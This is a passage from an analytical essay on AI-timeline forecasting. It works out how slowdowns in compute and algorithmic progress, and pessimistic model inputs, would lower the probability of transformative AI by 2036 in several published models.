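which gives a ≈ 2.6g. Effective compute then grows at 3.6g, compared with 1.95g in the original formula. If the growth rate of compute halved just as AI took over research, effective compute would grow at 1.8 times the old g, only about 7% more slowly than before. With r above about 1.5, the equation has no steady solution, and progress would accelerate without any new chips.

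This calculation uses the Cobb–Douglas formula. If compute is a much tighter bottleneck than that formula allows, the original result stands. But METR's finding at Anthropic fits poorly with such a tight bottleneck, because progress in capabilities sped up while growth in training compute did not. A bottleneck that tight could explain the finding only if compute for experiments grew much faster, as Tadepalli argues.

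### Why the probability thins out after 2030

In a compute-based model, the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows that year. A slowdown in 2030 would spread the same growth over more years, so each later year would get less of the probability. The probability for the years before 2030 would stay the same.

Suppose a forecaster is so unsure how much compute transformative AI requires that she gives each further order of magnitude (OOM) a 5% chance of containing the required amount. Suppose also that physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold until the end of 2030, so effective compute grows by about 1.1 OOM a year. After that, physical compute grows only 1.6-fold a year.

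| After 2030 | OOM per year | TAI in 2027–2030 | TAI in 2031–2036 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 1.1 | 22% | 33% | 55% |
| Only physical compute slows | 0.7 | 22% | 21% | 43% |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 0.37 | 22% | 11% | 33% |

Even the severe slowdown does not change the 22% probability that TAI arrives by 2030. A slowdown after 2030 is therefore an argument for a low probability by 2036 only if one already thinks TAI is unlikely in the next four years.

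A slowdown in compute growth would have a larger effect on later decades. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that if AI hasn't crossed the crucial thresholds at the training scale reached around 2030, crossing them could take decades, because training compute will grow only a third or a quarter as fast as it does now. Progress like that from about six years of scaling after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The essay's forecast applies only if reinforcement learning fails to create new abilities that are general enough. The rapid growth of time horizons in 2026 makes that failure less likely, but most of the evidence comes from tasks that a program can score.

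Some of the models already include a slowdown, so adjusting their results for one would count it twice. The Direct Approach limits the cost of the largest training run to a small share of world output. In the AI Futures Project's model, growth in compute and staff slows as the simulation runs further ahead, which helps to push the late end of the forecast further out, according to one of the modellers. *GATE* doesn't explicitly include the kind of lead times Epoch described in 2025, so its results need more correction.

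### Deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for compute to depart from its trend before 2030, along with a loss of investor confidence and shortages of chips or energy. Most of the forecasts leave out a deliberate slowdown, though Barnett's personal forecast allows for one. The AI Futures Project says it excludes this possibility, while the Direct Approach and Davidson's model have no input for it.

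Policy proposals differ in how much they would slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive wants the whole industry to slow down, whereas the company's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would only determine which developers AI regulation covers. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a separate post on domestic regulation.

Unlike a shortage of money or chips around 2030, a law or treaty could reduce the probability of TAI before 2030. In the example above, suppose an agreement stops all growth in training compute from the start of 2028 to the end of 2030 but does not restrict research on algorithms. Effective compute grows by 2.6 OOM by the end of 2030 instead of 4.4, and the chance of TAI by then falls from 22% to 13%. If growth resumes at its old rate in 2031, the probability by the end of 2036 is 46% instead of 55%. This 2036 probability would be higher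 than 46% if companies kept buying chips during the halt, because they could start much larger training runs as soon as the agreement ended.

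## Settings that bring each model below ten percent

A sceptic can lower a model's probability for 2036 by changing its inputs or by doubting the model itself. Modellers have published few runs with very pessimistic inputs, so most of the 2036 figures below are hand calculations from published inputs and results.

### The tournament forecasters' inputs

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people who had done extremely well in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating on 31 October 2022. Two of the questions, on the cost of the largest AI training run and the efficiency of training image classifiers, roughly matched inputs to the Direct Approach. Hadshar put the answers into the model and left its compute requirement and hardware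 growth unchanged.

| | Epoch's original defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, OOM per year, before the 0.66 factor | 0.35–0.75 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Growth in that cost per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median arrival of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
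| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by the end of 2036 (by hand) | 50% | About 20% | About 24% |

The last row compares growth in effective compute. With the middle of each range, it grows by about 10.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) from 2023 to 2036 under the original defaults, 4.5 under the superforecasters' inputs and 5.1 under the experts'. Hardware accounts for 2.8 OOM in every case. The superforecasters start from lower spending, which lowers their figure by 0.2 OOM to 4.3. In Epoch's sample run, the probability is 10% after 2.4 OOM of growth and 50% after 10.2. The superforecasters' 4.3 OOM is about a quarter of the way between those two points, which gives a probability of 20%.

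Even with these inputs, the Direct Approach gives a probability above ten percent, and excluding the years up to 2026 lowers it by only a few percentage points. The compute requirement is so uncertain that a substantial part of its distribution lies only a few orders of magnitude above what developers had reached by 2023.

The forecasters' inputs have also proved inaccurate. If the largest run cost $35 million in 2024 and that cost grew by 11% a year, the largest run in 2026 would cost $43 million. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which would cost nearly $500 million at the chip prices the Direct Approach assumes. But a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost only about $60 million at the model's 2026 prices, and Anthropic stayed below that size for most of its 2026 models. Some of the tournament's teams had argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would hold down the cost of each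 run, which was wrong for the largest run but had some merit for many of the others.

Better algorithms don't fit the superforecasters' other forecast, though, a range for algorithmic progress that amounts to 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues inferred about 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval starting at 1.9-fold. The tournament had asked about the efficiency of image classifiers compared with AlexNet, and some teams expected little improvement because hardly anyone was still working on that benchmark. One pointed out that OpenAI's public page for new results had received no submissions. This reasoning was sensible for the benchmark but has little bearing on language models.

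If efficiency has tripled each year since 2023, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 10^27.4 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. With the superforecasters' inputs, effective compute would not reach that level until 2029 or 2030.

### Raising the Direct Approach's compute requirement

A sceptic who accepts what has happened so far can still expect slower growth from now on, or a much higher compute requirement. Barnett's distribution for the requirement has a standard deviation of 3 OOM, so its 10th percentile is 3.8 OOM below its median. The probability is therefore ten percent if the median is 3.8 OOM above the effective compute reached by the end of 2036.

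The table starts from 10^27.4 FLOP at the end of 2026. In the first two rows, physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold until the end of 2030, after which physical compute grows 1.6-fold a year.

| Growth from 2027 | Effective compute at the end of 2036 (FLOP) | Median requirement for a 10% probability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Only physical compute slows after 2030 | 10^35.8 | 10^39.6 |
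| Algorithms slow in proportion | 10^33.9 | 10^37.8 |
| The superforecasters' pace from January 2027 | 10^30.9 | 10^34.7 |

The first two requirements are hard to get from scaling laws. Epoch AI's original central figure was 10^35.1, which it considered a soft upper bound and later lowered to 10^32.2. A median of 10^37.8 would be 500 times the original figure. A sceptic could reach it by requiring AI to imitate text much longer than one paper, since each tenfold increase in length adds 6.5 orders of magnitude. This is the least arbitrary way to do so, because a scientific paper leaves out most of the work behind it. But it also assumes that AI has to learn research by imitating text, and reinforcement learning has made that less likely.

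In the third row, the requirement is not unusual, but effective compute grows by only about 0.35 OOM a year from next month, a third of the recent pace. Growth would be close to that if the largest training runs stayed at 10^26 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year. Kaplan's remark that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP makes it more believable than it was a year ago that runs will stay that size. But it also makes such slow efficiency gains less believable, because a company can only stay at the frontier with small runs if its algorithms are improving quickly.

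### Davidson's simulation

In Davidson's simulation, a requirement of 10^33 FLOP leads to full automation in 2038 if AI does not have the option of thinking for longer, and each further tenfold increase adds about two years. The largest requirement that still allows full automation by the end of 2036 is therefore about 10^32.5 FLOP. Letting AI think for longer brings full automation forward by about five years, which raises that limit to about 10^35 FLOP.

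If errors in the other inputs roughly cancel, the probability for 2036 is the probability that full automation takes less than 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. To put that below ten percent, a sceptic would need to be more than 90% sure that the requirement is higher. That is not an extreme view, since Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP.

A probability below ten percent is much harder to defend with the growth rates of the 2025 re-parameterisation. At those rates, a training requirement of 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's median, leads to full automation in late 2034, and each further order of magnitude adds only about 1.6 years. Full automation therefore arrives by the end of 2036 unless the requirement exceeds about 10^37.3 FLOP, or 20 times the median, and a sceptic has to be 90% sure that it does.

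With Davidson's wide uncertainty and original growth rates, the median has to be even higher for the probability to fall to 10%. His simulations give 60% by the end of 2036 with a median of 10^31 and 32% with a median of 10^36. A straight line through these two points reaches 10% at a median of about 10^40. A bell-shaped distribution, which thins out more slowly, reaches it at nearly 10^42.

The effective compute gap makes a sceptical forecast harder to defend. Davidson thinks that avoiding AGI until 2060 would probably take both a very high requirement and a narrow gap, which delays AI's help with research. But with those settings, his formula for the automation curve implies that present-day AI automates nothing. The table uses a requirement of 10^37.3.

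| Gap | 5% of tasks automated at | 20% automated at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM | 10^34.6 FLOP | 10^35.3 FLOP |
| 8 OOM | 10^26.4 FLOP | 10^29.3 FLOP |

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to at most about 10^30.7 FLOP in 2020 terms. With the narrow gap, AI would still be nearly four orders of magnitude of compute away from doing any noticeable share of the world's cognitive work, which is very hard to reconcile with how much coding AI already does. The wide gap fits the present much better, but it implies that AI should already be speeding up research.

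To escape this, a sceptic can combine the wide gap with stronger bottlenecks, as one critic of the model did. Davidson's limit on the gain from automating a share x of research tasks has the same form as Tadepalli's:

(1 − x)^−(1 + 1/(−ρ))

His default ρ of −0.5 gives a limit of 8 when AI does half the tasks. The critic's −1.25 gives 3.5.

METR's findings at Anthropic limit how far stronger bottlenecks can lower the probability. METR's central estimate requires a labour uplift of about six. With ρ at −0.5, AI could produce that uplift by doing 45% of research tasks, but with ρ at −1.25 it would have to do 63%. Stronger bottlenecks therefore imply that AI has already taken over more of the work. A sceptic can reply that METR overestimated the acceleration, or that the last third of the tasks is vastly harder than the rest. The second reply is stronger because no measurement of current AI can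 rule it out.

Investment is another check. Only about a tenth of the runs in Davidson's main set reach wake-up, the point when investment accelerates, by the end of 2026. If these are mostly the same runs that finish first, they reach full automation by about 2030. Spending at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year looks a lot like wake-up. But investors may still be overestimating AI, in which case spending will fall and the slow runs will turn out to be right.

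### GATE with ordinary investment

*GATE* gives no probability, but its automation curve implies that AI would do no larger a share of tasks at the end of 2036 than in 2025 if the largest training run grew only through better chips and software at their starting rates. Effective compute would then reach 10^29.9 FLOP, short of the 10^30.5 at which automation starts to rise above its initial 10%. Even then, longer thinking can add the equivalent of 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute, and with it AI would do nearly 40% of tasks.

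The pessimist therefore has to deny both that companies will spend more on training and that AI gains much from longer thinking. Grok 4's training run was already ten times as large as the one *GATE* starts from, and reasoning models owe much of their ability to longer thinking. The pessimist also has to accept the documentation's requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP without converting it from 2020 to 2025 algorithms. The conversion lowers the whole curve by 2.4 orders of magnitude, and AI then does considerably more than a third of tasks by 2036, even without longer thinking.

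Users can slow the economy in *GATE* in other ways, for example by adding land or natural resources as a factor in fixed supply. These settings mainly limit growth, so they give less reason to doubt TAI, which depends on what AI could do if people deployed it widely.

As Epoch AI notes, *GATE* also assumes that AI can eventually do any task, and changing the compute settings doesn't remove that assumption. Davidson's model makes the same assumption and, as the AI Futures Project points out, uses the same method to estimate the compute requirement. If either the assumption or the method is wrong, both models are wrong.

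### How slowly time horizons would have to grow

The time-horizon models can only miss 2036 if growth slows sharply or the required horizon is very long. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, 128 months before the end of 2036. For a required horizon of R hours, AI misses the date if the average doubling time is longer than

128 / log₂(R / 16) months

Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000 / 16), or about 7, doublings, so the horizon would have to double less than once every 18 months. The table repeats the calculation starting from the horizon of about 40 hours that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra in November, and from a twentieth of that, in line with Greenblatt's estimate for real software work.

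| Required horizon | From 16 hours in April 2026 | From 40 hours in November 2026 | From 2 hours on real work in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 38 months | 59 months | 19 months |
| One working year | 18 months | 22 months | 12 months |
| Ten working years | 12 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| A hundred working years | 9 months | 10 months | 7 months |

The task horizon has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023 and every 6.4 months since 2019. If transformative AI requires a horizon of one working year, growth from the April measurement would have to be about four times slower than the recent pace for a decade to keep AI from reaching it by 2036. If it requires a hundred working years and the starting horizon is measured on real work, growth at the average rate since 2019 reaches that level only about a year before the 2036 cutoff.

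With a few more pessimistic choices, the long-run trend reaches the required horizon only after 2036. Naam's central estimate of the task horizon for real work at OpenAI was 12 minutes at 80% reliability in September 2026. Reaching a hundred working years from there takes 20 doublings, which at 6.4 months each would end in the spring of 2037. This setting assumes that the trend continues for ten years. But it combines the lowest estimate of today's horizon, the slower of the two growth rates, and a required horizon close to the longest used by any AI Futures Project forecaster.

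The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November measurement showed no such slowdown in 2026. Even a return to threefold growth would not be slow enough to support the sceptic's case, because the horizon would still rise from 40 hours to a working year in mid-2030 and a hundred working years in 2034.

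The case is more serious if compute growth also slows. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, horizons double about every seven months when compute quadruples each year. If compute growth falls to 1.6-fold a year after 2030, the horizon on METR's tasks rises from 40 hours to about 39 working years by the end of 2036. The horizon on real work rises from two hours to only about two working years over the same period.

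A sceptic who thinks AI must be able to handle real projects that take ten working years can therefore expect transformative AI to arrive after 2036 without assuming a collapse in investment. That threshold is not unusual, since Lifland's median requirement in 2025 was also ten years. Of the ways to push a model's date past 2036, this one conflicts least with the evidence.

This scenario still requires the faster growth since 2023 to end at once and AI to contribute almost nothing to research. The first condition is necessary because, if the same slowdown in compute starts from a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon on real work passes a hundred working years before 2037. The second is necessary because the formula treats compute for experiments as the only input. Three years of measurements count against the first condition, and METR's evidence from Anthropic counts against the second.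 A forecaster could reasonably give this scenario a probability of perhaps 25%, but she would have to give it about 90% to bring the model below ten percent by this route alone.

### When no time horizon is long enough

Success on METR's tasks might also never amount to TAI, however long the tasks are. The tasks are tidier than ordinary work, and that difference would matter as much at a horizon of eight years as at eight hours.

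METR does not count a set of short, independent tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

That example partly answers the objection. An agent can hardly spend a year on one connected project without choosing between approaches, noticing that one has failed and remembering why. A long enough horizon would therefore be evidence of some of the judgement that sceptics say AI lacks. But a program still scores the result, and an agent with a reliable test can make up for poor judgement by trying many things quickly. Scientists have no such test when they decide which question is worth five years of work.

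If the sceptic thinks there is no other way to reach TAI by 2036, her probability of TAI by then is (1 − q) × P, where q is her probability that no horizon on such tasks would be enough and P is the model's probability of TAI if some horizon is enough. Lifland's forecasts imply that P is at least 50% for AI that matches top experts, so q has to exceed 80% to bring her probability below 10%. With Halstead's minimum of 35%, q has to exceed 71%.

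The published evidence does not justify that much confidence. Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote two research papers, both of them bad, and the agents were worst at this kind of judgement. But METR's ratings of AI models at designing evaluations rose from clear failure to borderline success within a year. Judgement on hard-to-score work seems to improve as task horizons grow, although there are too few ratings to tell how fast.

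### Doubting the model instead of its inputs

Instead of defending a particular setting, a sceptic can give the models little weight. If a model gives 60% and her alternative gives zero, she stays below ten percent only if her trust in the model is below one sixth. More generally, with a model probability p and an alternative probability b, her trust has to be below

(10% − b) / (p − b)

| Model's probability for 2036 | Maximum trust if the alternative is 0% | If it is 3% | If it is 5% |
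|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (Davidson, original requirement) | 31% | 24% | 19% |
| 44% (Direct Approach of May 2023, if nothing arrives by the end of 2026) | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| 60% (Davidson, lower requirement) | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 81% (Halstead, AC only) | 12% | 9% | 7% |

Even if all these models are useless, a zero probability of transformative AI by 2036 is hard to defend, because AI could still transform the world through some development that they leave out. Davidson's 2021 estimate, from base rates alone, was 8% for AGI by 2036. If a sceptic used that figure as her alternative to a model that gives 60%, she would have to give the model less than 4% of the weight to keep her overall probability below ten percent.

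The tournament's forecasters are an example of very low trust in a model. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the probability of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%, whereas the Direct Approach gave 53% with their own inputs. If their alternative to the model gave a probability of zero, their trust in the model was about 7%. The experts answered 16%, against 65% from the model, which implies trust of about 25% on the same assumption.

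Those figures overstate the superforecasters' doubts about AI's abilities, because the survey defined TAI by economic growth, requiring world output in some year to exceed 115% of its previous peak. A forecaster could think that AI will do most cognitive work by 2070 and still answer "no" because of regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of physical capital. The survey didn't ask the superforecasters to separate doubts about growth from doubts about AI's abilities, but if they thought that such AI had a one-in-four chance of producing 15% growth, their answer fits a trust of 28% in the model.

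The superforecasters' answers are also less precise than the decimals suggest. During the tournament, their median probability of growth above 15% by 2100 was 2.75%, lower than their later answer for the shorter period to 2070. The difference is small, and both numbers are far below the model's. They show that the superforecasters firmly believed explosive growth was very unlikely, but they aren't a calibrated estimate of how much to trust a model of AI capability.

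The same forecasters were also too pessimistic about the two inputs that can now be checked against what happened. This should somewhat reduce confidence in their overall answer, though they could still be right about economic growth despite misjudging the pace of algorithmic progress.

Trust in a model should also change with its record. Suppose a sceptic started with one-sixth trust in a model, or odds of 1 to 5. The model implied a 60% chance of the past two years' progress, while her alternative, in which AI soon stalls, implied 20%. Her odds become 3 to 5, her trust rises to 38%, and a model probability of 60% for TAI by 2036 now contributes 23 percentage points to her forecast. To stay below ten percent, she needs an alternative that predicted fast progress on coding and benchmarks but still implies no TAI by 2036.

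### The sceptic's best case

One such alternative starts from the premise that AI has improved fastest where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning needs something to reward. In this scenario, this training stops expanding rapidly, and compute growth also slows around 2030. AI takes over the checkable half of research and people keep the other half, so research settles at less than twice its old pace. By 2036, AI writes nearly all software and does much of the office work, but it still can't run a research programme or a company without people to decide what is worth doing. Its effect on the world is closer to that of the internet than the industrial revolution.

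This story accepts nearly every measurement of 2025 and 2026, including METR's finding at Anthropic. It doesn't depend on an enormous compute requirement or on investors losing their nerve. A sceptic could put numbers on it like this:

- 70% that AI masters long, checkable projects early enough
- 20% that it also learns the judgement needed for open-ended work by 2036, if it masters those projects
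- 70% that no war, regulation or financial crash delays it beyond 2036

The product is 9.8%, and it depends mostly on the middle figure. Raising that figure to 40% brings the product to 20%, and raising it to 60% brings it to 29%, with the other two figures unchanged.

Twenty percent is low for a skill on which METR's ratings rose noticeably in one year and which has ten more years to improve. A sceptic can reply that the ratings cover one kind of work, that METR's own staff did the rating, and that designing evaluations of borderline quality is far from running a research programme. She can add that judgement may improve quickly to the level of a competent junior researcher and then stall, because there are few examples of excellent judgement to learn from and each takes years to prove right. The evidence from 2026 neither excludes nor shows such a stall, so she is relying on a prediction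 about levels of judgement that no one has yet observed in a model.

The calculation also leaves out the other way AI can qualify as TAI under Karnofsky's definition, which is through the science behind another transformative technology. In some fields, such as materials or drug design, researchers can check much of the work by experiment. If AI that masters checkable projects but lacks broad judgement has even a 10% chance of qualifying this way, the total rises by 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 4 percentage points, to just under 14%. To bring it back below ten percent, the sceptic would have to cut her estimate for open-ended judgement from 20% to about 11%.
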